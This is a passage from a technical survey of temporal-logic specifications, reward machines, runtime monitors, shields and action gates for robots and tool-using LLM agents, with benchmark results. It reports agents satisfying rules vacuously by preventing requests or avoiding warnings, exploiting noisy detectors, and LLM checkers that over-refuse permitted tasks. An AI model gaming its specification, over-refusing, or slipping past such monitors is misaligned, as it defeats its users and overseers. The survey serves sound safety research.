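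*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas to trigger a reward machine's transitions, so an event can be a pattern over time, such as "too close to the car in front for ten steps". In a motorway simulation, the paper uses such events to balance speed, safety and a preference for the right-hand lane. The designer chooses the penalties.

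Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' clearest result comes from balancing a pole on a cart. The cart has to visit region A on the left, then move to region B on the right and stay there. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after the visit to A, and 10 in B. Some agents stayed on the left and kept collecting 2 per step. The researchers added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays left of centre for 300 consecutive steps beginning between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs with this machine reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some of the ten without it stalled at about 800.

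In another test, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door. On the largest grid, agents with the reward machine averaged a reward of 0.98, compared with 0.20 for agents without it. An average of 0.20 corresponds to one successful training run out of five. But the events in this task, such as having the key, don't require STL. The gain comes from the reward machine's intermediate reward and memory.

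Reward machines do less well in continuous environments when rewards are rare. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) had a simulated four-legged robot visit two places in order. A reward machine with counterfactual experiences and shaping succeeded in 1.2 per cent of runs, compared with 98.8 per cent for their method. Their method learns from failures by treating the place the robot reached as if it had been the goal. Without this step, average success across nearly all their tasks fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent.

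### Physical robots

Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy to move an arm to three points in a storage cabinet in a fixed order without hitting the wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs. They report that it also worked on a real UR5e, an industrial arm with six joints, but give no success rate. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and the policy chose its actions from the simulated state, so the test did not involve uncertain sensing. *Signal Temporal Logic Compliant Co-design of Planning and Control* (2025) describes a similar demonstration in which a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, satisfied an STL formula from different starting positions.

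Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, went further. They recorded 130 demonstrations in which a UR5e picks up a box of crackers, pours into the left bowl, the right bowl or both, and puts the box down. The robot learned from these without seeing any formula. When it receives one, it repeats three steps:

1. A policy proposes several short movements based on the camera images.
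2. A second network predicts which propositions each movement will lead to next, such as "pouring left".
3. The automaton's current state determines which predicted outcome brings the formula closest to acceptance, and the robot carries out that movement.

Four formulas were tested in 20 trials each. One required the robot to keep the box upright until it was near the bowl, and another required it to stay out of an unsafe region. The method did much better than one that ranked the same kind of proposals by STL robustness. A fifth formula required the robot to pour left and then right repeatedly, which no demonstration showed in full. The robot completed three cycles in each of the five trials. Five trials are too few to show high reliability, because a robot that succeeds only 55 per cent of the time would still succeed in all five about 5 per cent of the time.

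In simulation, the same approach satisfied six combined instructions about a switch, a drawer and a sliding door in 94.3 per cent of runs on average. Zoellner and colleagues point out that the robot looks only one outcome ahead, so it is not guaranteed to satisfy a given formula.

### What the results say about human preferences

SpecRLBench provides good evidence that agents can handle the logic of sequences and prohibitions, but much weaker evidence about how well they follow human preferences. Its propositions are letters and coloured regions, which the simulator detects without error. Researchers wrote the formulas to vary their structure, and requirements such as visiting magenta before blue don't reflect what anyone wants. The robot arm reaches but does not grasp anything. The benchmark counts a run as successful if it satisfies the formula, and does not measure whether a person would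 be pleased with the result.

The cracker-pouring robot avoids two of these limits, because it handles a real object and has to detect events with a camera. A person in a kitchen would also want the box kept "upright until near the bowl". But the labels come from the tracked position and tilt of the box, so a pour can count as a success even if the crackers miss the bowl.

Tests of robots that were not trained on formulas more often use rules that resemble real ones. According to *MANIGUARD* (2026), several recent safety tests for robot arms mainly check single states, which makes it hard to test the order of events. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses LTLf to check seven general-purpose robot policies on 90 simulated household and tabletop tasks. Its rules draw on a US food code and a workplace safety manual. Under one rule, a robot that has touched raw food must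 not touch anything clean until it has sanitized. *SafeManip* counts violations per occasion on which a rule applies, because a robot that never touches raw food cannot break this rule. Policies that completed more tasks were not necessarily safer, and successful runs still contained violations. The simulator again supplies perfect labels.

*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) found that a benchmark can pass runs that fail the task as ordinarily understood, and fail runs that accomplish it. One simulated robot had to put two mugs on two plates, and the benchmark counted 47 successes. When the robot continued for one more second, the mugs stayed in place throughout that second in only 16 of the 47 runs. In one case, the gripper was still holding the mug and lifted it off again. The benchmark counted five runs of the same task by another robot as failures because a mug was up to 4 millimetres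 too far from the centre of its plate, though both mugs were standing on their plates.

A temporal formula that requires the mugs to stay put can catch the first problem, but someone still has to choose its thresholds. In a task with a stove, 42 of one robot's 49 successful runs exceeded a contact-force limit of 140 newtons, which comes from an international standard. When Mensah and Kress-Gazit allowed brief presses of up to 280 newtons, only 15 runs broke the rule. The right formula depends on what the people near the robot would accept, and neither this study nor the others from 2025 and 2026 asked them. The people who taught the table-setting robot did judge its runs, but the experimenters had set the tasks.

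## What happens when the specification or its event detectors are wrong?

A robot can follow its specification perfectly and still shred papers its owner wanted to keep. The formula may not express what the owner meant, whether a person, a language model or a learning program wrote it. Or the formula may be right but the labelling function wrong, so that the robot mistakes "no" for "yes" and acts on a permission nobody gave. Fixing one of these errors does not fix the other.

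### Satisfying the formula but not the wish

Suppose an office robot has to answer every request, which we write as G(request → F answer). A run without requests satisfies this formula vacuously, because the "if" part is never true. The robot can satisfy the formula this way by muting its microphone or staying away from people.

Training can favour preventing requests over answering them. If the robot answers each request with probability 0.95 and ten requests arrive, it satisfies the formula with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If it prevents the requests, the probability is 1. Adding F request to the formula does not help, because a day without requests would then count as a violation, and the robot might pester people until they asked for something. A designer can forbid muting the microphone, but must also think of every other way to prevent requests.

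The designer may also formalize the desk owner's rule incorrectly, for example by writing (not shred) U ask when the owner needed (not shred) U permission. The trace {ask}, {refusal}, {shred} satisfies the first formula, so it allows the robot to shred the papers even after the owner refuses.

A vacuity check tests whether part of a formula affected whether a run satisfied it. The check replaces that part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and tests the run again. If the run still satisfies the formula, the part did not affect the result.

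| Run | Original formula | Formula after the replacement | Does the run still satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| { }, { }, { } | G(request → F answer) | G(not request) | yes, so "answer" did no work |
| {request}, {answer}, { } | G(request → F answer) | G(not request) | no |
| {ask}, {refusal}, {shred} | (not shred) U ask | false | no |

The check flags the robot that nobody could reach, but passes the one that ignored the refusal. In the last row, "ask" matters because the formula would be false without it. But the check tests only the parts a formula contains, so it cannot detect that this one leaves out the reply.

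### Vacuity in trained agents

Vacuity checks come from the verification of hardware and software. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, applied them to trained agents. One test used FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The formula was

F goal and G(not hole) and G(act → F reset).

One eight-move route to the goal passes an activation square and later a reset square. Another route of the same length avoids both squares. The two routes both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward, but only the first requires the agent to do a reset.

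Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards and computed a vacuity score, the share of an agent's successful runs in which "reset" played no part in satisfying the formula. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula at the end scored 0.24 higher on average than comparable agents. Agents with additional shaping rewards scored 0.17 lower, and agents trained on the task reward alone did not differ clearly from the rest. The shaping did not change which policies were optimal, so it only affected which optimal policy the agents found.

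In a taxi game, the formula required a visit to a maintenance point after a warning. Every agent learned to avoid the warning, so their perfect compliance is no evidence that they would visit the maintenance point after one.

If two agents are otherwise equal, Bacchiani recommends choosing the one that exercises the clause. This makes sense when the trigger is harmless, as in FrozenLake, but it would be a mistake for duties to make amends. A robot that never breaks anything satisfies "report every breakage" vacuously, but people would still prefer it to one that breaks things and reports them. Bacchiani also recommends adding test scenarios that force the trigger to occur, which avoids this problem and serves the same purpose as having the desk owner refuse in some training runs.

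### Grading violations

A formula can also be right in outline but too crude in its verdict. Under G(not decoration), a robot that breaks one decoration in ten years has failed as completely as one that breaks something at every step. Robust LTL, which Tabuada and Neider introduced in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic* (2016), keeps the formulas of LTL but gives them five truth values instead of two. For "always *p*", these are, from best to worst:

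1. *p* is true at every step.
2. *p* is false at some steps, but from some point on it is always true.
3. *p* is false again and again, but also true again and again, forever.
4. *p* is true at some steps, but from some point on it is always false.
5. *p* is never true.

The robot with one broken decoration gets the second-best value. These values depend on how persistently a condition holds, whereas STL robustness measures a margin.

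The values also prevent one kind of vacuous satisfaction. Suppose a robot must always be punctual provided that the lift always works, written (G lift) → (G punctual). In ordinary LTL, a single lift failure makes the "if" part false, so the robot satisfies the formula even if it never delivers anything again. In robust LTL, the formula is fully true only if the "then" part has a truth value at least as high as the "if" part. After one lift failure, the robot must therefore still eventually become punctual and stay punctual.

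Robust LTL does not count violations. Breaking one decoration receives the same value as breaking a thousand, as long as the breakages eventually stop. On finite traces, the second and third values merge because both depend only on the last step. A single decoration broken at the last step would therefore be rated worse than ten broken earlier. This makes the logic better suited to tasks that run indefinitely than to errands that end.

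### Agents trained on a faulty formula

The most direct evidence would come from giving agents a deliberately wrong formula and measuring the harm, but such experiments seem to be rare. Bacchiani proves that weakening one clause, retraining the agent and comparing its behaviour can mislead. If some policy is certain to satisfy the full formula, it is also certain to satisfy the weaker one, so it is optimal for both. Any difference between the agents may then depend only on which optimal policy each one found.

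Similarly, a desk robot trained on the faulty rule that mentions only asking may happen to wait for a "yes", so its good behaviour does not show that the rule is right.

Bacchiani also ran a comparison without this weakness. One formula required a visit to the activation square in FrozenLake and another forbade it, and the task reward was the same for both. For each formula, all 50 agents trained on it learned to satisfy it. An agent given the wrong one of two such formulas will reliably do the wrong thing, since nothing in its training indicates what the designer meant.

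Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, deal with formulas that are correct but too coarse to learn from. In their example, an agent has to pass through a middle region on its way to a goal, but part of that region is a trap it can never leave. Their program, AutoSpec, splits the specification into stages and trains a policy for each. If a stage succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec examines sample runs and tries four repairs, in this order:

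1. It shrinks the target region to the part that the agent actually reached, and removes places that led to violations from the safe region.
2. It adds a waypoint.
3. It removes starting points from which the agent failed.
4. It looks for another route through the existing stages.

AutoSpec keeps the first repair that raises the success rate above a chosen threshold. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the repaired specification also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec cannot loosen a rule that is too strict. It also cannot detect wishes that the original left out, so it would not add the owner's reply to a rule that mentions only asking.

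### One false event

Even with the right formula, an automaton can end up in the wrong state if its labels are wrong. If the detector reports coffee when the robot's tray is empty, the automaton moves from "start" to "has coffee", and the robot sets off for the office. A later label of "no coffee here" does not move the automaton back, because a robot that does have coffee gets the same label once it leaves the coffee machine for the office.

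Long runs make such errors likely. If a detector gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one in 200 steps is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the detector may give no more than one false alarm in about 3,900 steps. How much damage a false alarm does depends on what the machine has to remember:

| What the machine tracks | False event | How long the machine stays wrong |
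|---|---|---|
| Whether a decoration has ever broken | decoration | for the rest of the run, unless one really breaks |
| Whether the number of charger visits is even | charger | until another error cancels the first |
| Whether the robot has coffee | coffee | until the robot really picks up coffee |
| Whether the robot is at the charger now | charger | one step |

The effect of a missed event depends on the event. If the detector misses the coffee, the robot can fetch it again, but if it misses a broken decoration, the machine never registers the break.

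### Digging the same square again

In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that an agent can learn to exploit detector errors instead of allowing for them. Their simulated robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot. It receives a reward of 1 for delivering gold and loses 0.05 per move, and the run ends when it reaches the depot, with or without gold. The robot cannot tell gold from worthless minerals. It has only an estimated probability that digging in each square yields gold.

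The simplest method, thresholding, treats an event as certain if its probability is at least 0.5 and as absent otherwise. Agents using this method did well while the errors were small, but failed as soon as thresholding misclassified one square.

Another method, independent belief updating, keeps a probability *b(u)* for every machine state *u*. After each step, it computes

*b′(u)* = Σ *b(u′)* *P(σ)*,

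where the sum covers every combination of an old state *u′* and a label *σ* that leads to *u*. This avoids an early commitment to one state, but it treats every step as a fresh chance for the event to happen. In the gold task, agents with this method usually dug the same square repeatedly.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) work through an example in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, a later version of this work. If a square has a 30 per cent chance of containing gold, the agent's belief that it has gold after *k* digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten. But either every dig on that square yields gold or none does, so the true probability stays at 0.3. Digging again is easier than walking to another square, and the agent's value estimates rise with its belief.

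In the 2022 experiment, an agent that updated its belief only on the first dig at each square handled errors much better. This method requires a list of distinct squares. A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it would also have to work out which images are likely to produce the same error.

The 2024 paper shows that keeping probabilities instead of thresholding them does help in some tasks. In one, an agent must drive through an intersection, collect a package and return, and it receives a delayed penalty for running a red light. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the intersection. The light is red less than half the time, so thresholding always gave the result "no violation", and the agent learned to reverse through red lights. With belief updating, the agent still had information about the risk of a violation, and it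 learned to wait for green.

In another task, belief updating failed and thresholding worked. A cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and has to make sure three kitchen chores are done. Each has a one in three chance of being done already, but the robot cannot check without entering the kitchen. Belief updating counts every step in the foyer as a new one in three chance that each chore is done. After ten steps, it puts the probability that all three are done at about 95 per cent, when the correct figure is 1 in 27, or 3.7 per cent. The robot wandered outside the kitchen and never did the chores. Thresholding treated every chore as undone, which was too pessimistic but sent the robot into the kitchen.

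Belief updating can also fail to lower the probability of a past event when new evidence rules it out. Suppose a robot bumps into a shelf in the dark and assigns a 50 per cent probability to having broken a decoration. When the light comes on, the robot sees that nothing is broken. The probability of the "failed" state should drop to zero, but the update can never lower it because that state has no exit. Li and colleagues use a similar example to prove that belief updating can be wrong in partly visible environments even with the best possible detector.

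One solution is to train a recurrent network that predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history. The network can learn that repeated digs add nothing and that later evidence may clear up an earlier doubt. In every environment tested, agents with this network did about as well as agents that knew the true state. However, somebody has to supply the true machine states during training, for 2,000 runs per environment in most of these experiments. The network also works for only one reward machine, and it may predict poorly after events that were rare in the training data.

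### Learning a machine from noisy events

Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, has to learn the reward machine itself from unreliable events. It first works out how far to trust each detection. If a coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee, the probability of coffee when it fires is still only 65 per cent. Only 2 of OfficeWorld's 108 squares have a coffee machine, so there is about one false alarm for every two real detections.

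Prob-IRM then draws ten definite traces from each uncertain one, and each event's chance of being included is its estimated probability. A logic-based learning program searches for a small reward machine that classifies most of these traces correctly. Each misclassified trace adds a penalty, which is higher for traces that came up often, so the program can treat a rare trace as noise. Meanwhile, the agent learns a policy that takes the probabilities of the machine states as input. If the machine predicts the outcomes of runs too poorly, the program searches for a new one.

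Parac and colleagues tested three levels of "sensor confidence", the probability that a detected event is real: 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The test is milder than it sounds, because for coffee in OfficeWorld a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a sensor that is right about 99.5 per cent of the time. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first events in the task were noisy. The first three tasks below are in OfficeWorld, and the others are in WaterWorld, where the agent steers a ball to touch moving balls of certain colours.

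| Task | Prob-IRM | Earlier method that ignores noise | Recurrent network without a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | solved at all levels | good only without noise | never solved reliably |
| Coffee and mail, then office | solved at all levels | good only without noise | failed |
| A, B, C, D in order | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | solved only without noise | failed |
| Red, green, blue in order | solved at all levels | good only without noise | learned much more slowly |
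| Red before green, blue at any time | solved at all levels | good only without noise | solved, but more slowly |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | solved at all levels | failed even without noise | failed |

A fourth group of agents received a correct, handcrafted machine. Prob-IRM usually reached about the same performance but took longer, because it had to learn a machine first. When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better. With the handcrafted machine, a little probability moved to "done" at every step, and runs sometimes ended before the robot had delivered anything. With the learned machine, this probability built up more slowly. So a machine that expresses the task correctly is not necessarily the best one to use with unreliable labels.

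At a confidence of 0.8, agents did well on tasks with sequences of up to three places, somewhat worse with four and very badly with five. If each detection has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, all five are correct only about a third of the time, so the program has few error-free examples to learn from.

Prob-IRM also requires certainty about when a run has ended and whether it succeeded, which Parac and colleagues suggest a human supervisor could provide. Because rare traces carry little weight, Prob-IRM can treat a rare but real event as noise. To limit this, it gives more weight to less common outcomes and generates extra examples from the previous machine. If an owner refused one request in a thousand, those refusals would still be hard to distinguish from microphone errors.

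Prob-IRM uses independent belief updating, which has the same weakness here as in the gold task. If the robot keeps bumping into a wall on a square where the coffee sensor fires, its belief in having coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. Parac and colleagues point out that the robot has learned nothing new, though they saw little effect of this in their experiments. The correct belief depends on what causes the sensor's errors. If a stain on the floor causes a false detection every time, the belief should stay at 0.65 instead of rising. If each reading has its own random error, two detections in a row are strong evidence, and the belief should already be above 0.99, which is higher than the update gives.

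### Finding and repairing an error

When an automaton gives a wrong verdict, a person can usually find out why. For example, if the record shows that the machine moved to "failed" at step 130 because of the label "decoration", someone can check the camera image from that step and, if nothing broke, delete the label and run the machine again. A program can also delete each reported event in turn and list those whose deletion reverses the verdict, but this does not reveal events that the detector missed.

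A neural reward model has no such list of events and states, so a wrong score is harder to trace to its cause. But wrong training labels can affect it more gradually, as Early and colleagues found, whereas a single wrong answer can badly mislead Rahmani and Fu's algorithm. A trained neural model may still react strongly to one misleading image. The experiments with noisy detectors did not test this, because they compared agents that use a reward machine with agents that have a recurrent memory, not with agents trained on a learned neural reward.

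*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its network learns an event detector and an automaton together, using the agent's rewards and either camera images or positions. It generally earned more reward than recurrent networks, especially in tasks with places to avoid, where violations bring immediate penalties. Nobody has to build a detector by hand, but the researchers did give the network the number of different events. The learned events have no names, like the groups of squares that Shehab and colleagues' program learned, which makes false events harder to correct.

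## What can a runtime monitor decide and prevent?

Even with the right formula and reliable labels, a runtime monitor can use only the part of a run that has already happened. That part is enough to decide some formulas, but others depend on everything that comes afterwards.

### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, base the monitor's verdict on all the ways in which the run could continue:

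- **Satisfied:** every continuation satisfies the formula.
- **Violated:** no continuation satisfies it.
- **Undecided:** some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

Consider a courier robot that never shuts down, so that its traces are infinite. It has three rules:

- It must never open the door before knocking: ((not open) U knock) or G(not open).
- It must eventually deliver its parcel: F deliver.
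- It must eventually answer every request: G(request → F answer).

The table shows the monitor's verdict after each step of one run.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | {request} | {knock} | {open} | {deliver} | {answer} |
| Door rule | undecided | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| Delivery rule | undecided | undecided | undecided | satisfied | satisfied |
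| Request rule | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

The knock settles the door rule, because any later opening comes after it. If the robot had opened the door at step 1, the verdict would have been "violated", and knocking afterwards would not have changed it. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out that once a run settles a formula, every continuation gives the same result, so a monitor never changes a "satisfied" or "violated" verdict.

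The delivery rule has no deadline, so the monitor can never report a violation, however late the robot is. The monitor can never reach a verdict on the request rule, because the robot may still answer an open request, and after it answers, someone may make another request that it never answers.

Bauer and colleagues turn a formula into a finite-state machine that outputs one of the three verdicts after each event and reports a settled formula at the earliest possible step. Suppose the robot must open the door at some point, but never after an alarm. If the alarm goes off before the door has ever been open, the monitor reports a violation at once, although the robot has not yet done anything wrong. A monitor that uses progression, the rewriting method, may report it later, because it is left with F open and G(not open) and has to detect that they contradict each other.

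### Which formulas can get a verdict

A formula is monitorable after a given beginning of a run if some continuation would lead to "satisfied" or "violated". If no continuation would, the beginning is called "ugly", and further monitoring is pointless. The door rule and the delivery rule are monitorable from the start. For the request rule, every beginning is ugly. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) explains this with the same formula.

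A formula can also stop being monitorable during a run. For example, a monitor for "the robot starts at the charger and keeps returning to it forever" reports a violation immediately if the robot starts anywhere else. If the robot starts at the charger, no finite sequence of later events can prove the formula true or false.

A monitor may never reach a verdict, even on a monitorable formula. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) gives the example of *p* U *q* on a run in which only *p* has occurred so far. A *q* would satisfy the formula and a step with neither *p* nor *q* would violate it, so the beginning is not ugly. But if *p* continues forever without *q*, the formula is false and the monitor stays at "undecided". The same happens with (not shred) U permission if the desk owner never replies and the robot keeps waiting.

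The 2008 paper splits "undecided" into "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated", depending on whether the formula would be true if the run ended now. In the table, the request rule would be presumably violated from step 0 to step 3 and presumably satisfied at step 4. An operator can use this to see that a request is open, but the verdict can keep switching for as long as the robot runs.

### Deadlines and formulas about the past

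A deadline makes the request rule monitorable. The formula

G(request → (answer or X answer or X X answer))

requires an answer in the same step as the request or in one of the next two. In the run above, the monitor would report a violation at step 2. It still could never report "satisfied", since another request may always follow.

Another repair uses past-time operators. O φ ("once φ") is true if φ is true now or was true at some earlier step. Y φ ("previously φ") is true if φ was true one step ago. φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") is true if ψ is true now or was true earlier, and φ has been true at every step after that. The monitor knows the value of such a formula at every step without waiting. It needs to store only one bit for each operator, and for "once" it computes

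(O knock now) = (knock now) or (O knock one step ago).

The door rule becomes G(open → O knock), which means the same as before. An owner who wants a new knock before every opening can write G(open → Y((not open) S knock)).

For the request rule, a past-time formula has to name a moment by which the answer must have come. For example, the robot may not go home while a request is open:

G(home → not ((not answer) S (request and not answer))).

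Going home at step 3 would violate this formula, but going home at step 4 would not. The new rule is weaker in one respect, because it lets a robot that never goes home leave a request open forever. Some change of meaning is unavoidable because formulas with the same meaning always get the same verdicts.

Past-time operators can also have time limits. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested a rule that allows an agent to export data only if someone gave consent in the last 24 hours. The monitor accepted an export made 12 hours after consent and reported a violation for one made 48 hours after consent.

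### From reporting to preventing

Runtime verification, as Bauer and colleagues define it, only detects violations. To prevent one, a program has to hold back each action until the monitor has checked it. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that such a gate keeps a run within the rules under four conditions:

1. Every action that has an effect passes through the gate.
2. The gate handles one action at a time, so it always checks against the complete history.
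3. It rejects every action that would break a rule.
4. A rejected action really does not happen, and neither does any action that the monitor fails to check.

The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. At the start nothing has happened, so no rule is broken. A blocked action changes nothing, and the gate allows an action only if the run still satisfies the rules afterwards.

Ferrando also separates attempts from effects. Suppose the rule is "never request a repair without approval", and an agent makes such a request. The gate blocks it, but the request did occur, so a monitor for this rule stays in "violated". If the gate blocks everything while the monitor is in that state, it will also reject later repairs that have approval. Resetting the monitor after each rejection could erase a record that the gate still needs, such as an earlier withdrawal of approval. Ferrando's gate instead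 checks whether the current request is allowed given the actions already carried out, and a separate log records the attempt.

A monitor that can only block actions is well suited to prohibitions, because a robot never breaks a prohibition by doing nothing. It cannot enforce a deadline, because a robot that answers too late has broken the rule by not acting in time, which left the monitor no action to block.

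### Looking ahead with a shield

A shield intervenes earlier. It blocks every action after which a violation might no longer be avoidable, even if the action itself breaks no rule. One can compute it on the product of the environment and the monitor:

1. Mark every pair of states in which the monitor reports a violation.
2. Mark every pair in which each available action might lead to a marked pair.
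3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing.
4. During the run, block every action that might lead to a marked pair.

Suppose the courier has three moves left to reach an office two squares away. If it moves closer or waits, it can still arrive in time. If it moves away, it will be three squares from the office with two moves left. The shield therefore blocks only the move away.

Suppose a door on the way may jam once and use up one of the robot's moves. If the robot waits, it has two moves left for two squares, and a jam would make it late, so the shield has to block waiting as well. A shield whose model leaves out the jam would allow the robot to wait, and its guarantee would not hold.

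The model must include everything that can happen, but it does not need probabilities. Including events that never occur makes the shield block more actions than necessary. If the starting pair is already marked, the shield cannot guarantee anything. It also never blocks an action to enforce F deliver, because the monitor for that formula never reports a violation, so the robot may wait forever. An agent whose actions are first blocked after training may perform badly, as Neufeld found in Pac-Man.

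### Order rules for agents that call tools

Much of the recent work concerns agents built on language models. These agents act through tool calls, which are requests to a program, for example to look up a purchase or issue a refund. Many company rules for these agents restrict the sequence of actions. "Verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund" becomes G(refund → O verified). The agent can always comply by not issuing the refund, so a simple gate that blocks refunds until the customer is verified can enforce the rule without a model of the customer or the database.

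*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a gate whose rules can refer to the results of earlier calls and the current contents of a database. One rule lets an agent look up an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if that customer owns the order. Whenever the model proposes a call, a constraint solver checks whether the run could still satisfy all the rules after that call. If not, the model has to propose something else.

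The solver uses only the rules. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", it allows the agent to open a file because closing it later would satisfy the rule. It does not check whether the file will close. A shield would take that kind of information from its model.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, in which a language model plays customers who make 115 requests to a shop and 50 to an airline. The table shows how often agents followed the rules without the gate and how many tasks they completed while following them.

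| Model and setting | Kept the rules, no gate | Completed within the rules, no gate | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5, shop | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 38% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 17% | 36% |

With Agent-C, every agent kept the rules in every run. The method guarantees this by construction, so the number of completed tasks is more informative. Qwen3-32B completed twice as many tasks as before. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks, the gate removed violations from 30 per cent of runs, but the share of tasks completed rose by less than two percentage points. Evidently, in most of the runs where the agent had broken a rule, it still failed the task once it kept the rule.

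With Qwen3-32B, the gate increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds. Memory use hardly changed.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for LLM agents. In one of them, which also used τ-bench, a system blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The review rates the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as very uncertain, because each depends on one or two studies in narrow fields.

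### Contracts and pending duties

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses each rule as a contract with two LTLf formulas. The first states what the agent may assume about its surroundings, for example that a policy service supplies valid refund limits. The second states what the agent must guarantee if that assumption holds, for example that it stays within those limits. If the service fails, the monitor does not count this as a violation by the agent.

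Because each customer session ends, the contracts can include duties without a deadline. If the agent must confirm every refund, the duty to confirm a refund stays open during the session until the agent does so. Before the session closes, the system reminds the agent of its open duties, and any still undone after that count as violations. For rules such as "at most two transfers", the system keeps the count outside the automaton.

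Xiao and colleagues tested the contracts on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks from seven fields, including banking, hotels and libraries. The written procedure permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others. The researchers compared the contracts with two alternatives, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
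|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The two alternatives prevented as much or nearly as much, but mostly by refusing too often. The difference grew with the length of the procedure. When the procedure had ten or more conditions, agents that had it in their prompt completed only 18 per cent of permitted tasks.

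The contracts also gave few false alarms on recorded runs of 23 models. They flagged fewer than 1 per cent of safe runs for 19 of the models and at most 4.5 per cent for the rest. But they caught only about 75 per cent of the unsafe runs, and only 55 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules missing from their library rather than to misread events. The 98 per cent from the live test is therefore not a good estimate of how many violations a contract library catches in general.

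### What the records leave out

Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from existing safety benchmarks through MonPoly, a monitor for past-time formulas with time limits and variables. They did not run any agents themselves. Their five general rules each require earlier approval or consent for one class of risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data out.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
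|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, runs by GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | none in the benchmark |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

The rules flagged 29 per cent of harmless runs, which is far too many for a gate that blocks actions automatically. Kekatos and colleagues recommend them only for choosing runs that a person should review. It also matters when a rule fires. In AgentDojo, a rule fired before the last harmful call in 52 per cent of the harmful runs and only at that call in another 18 per cent.

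The false alarms come mainly from the records. The rule "No deletion without approval" should allow a deletion that someone approved, but none of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the rule flags every deletion. Better software could not fix this, because each run has only one message from the user, who never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, by contrast, users gave permission before a change in 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs. None of the three benchmarks records times, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test the 24-hour consent rule.

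Records of where data came from matter just as much. Suppose an agent reads its owner's email, looks up past transactions and then makes a payment. In one run, the account number belongs to a supplier the owner has paid before. In another, it appears only in the text of an email. The agent makes the same three calls in both runs, so a monitor that receives only their names must give both runs the same verdict.

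Kekatos and colleagues changed the payment rule to fire only if the payee had never appeared in the account data. The rule then flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs instead of 11, but it also flagged fewer of the harmful runs, 70 per cent instead of 79. To make such rules possible more widely, they propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data, the approval it relies on, and the state before and after.

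Ferrando states the general principle that if two runs give a monitor the same observations but require different verdicts, the monitor cannot give the correct verdict on both. He demonstrated this with a gate that allowed a report about an incident only after someone had approved that incident. With full records, the gate stopped all six improper reports in the test and allowed both proper ones. When he removed the incident numbers from the records, approval for one incident also counted for another, and one improper report went out. When he removed the approvals, the gate blocked both proper reports.

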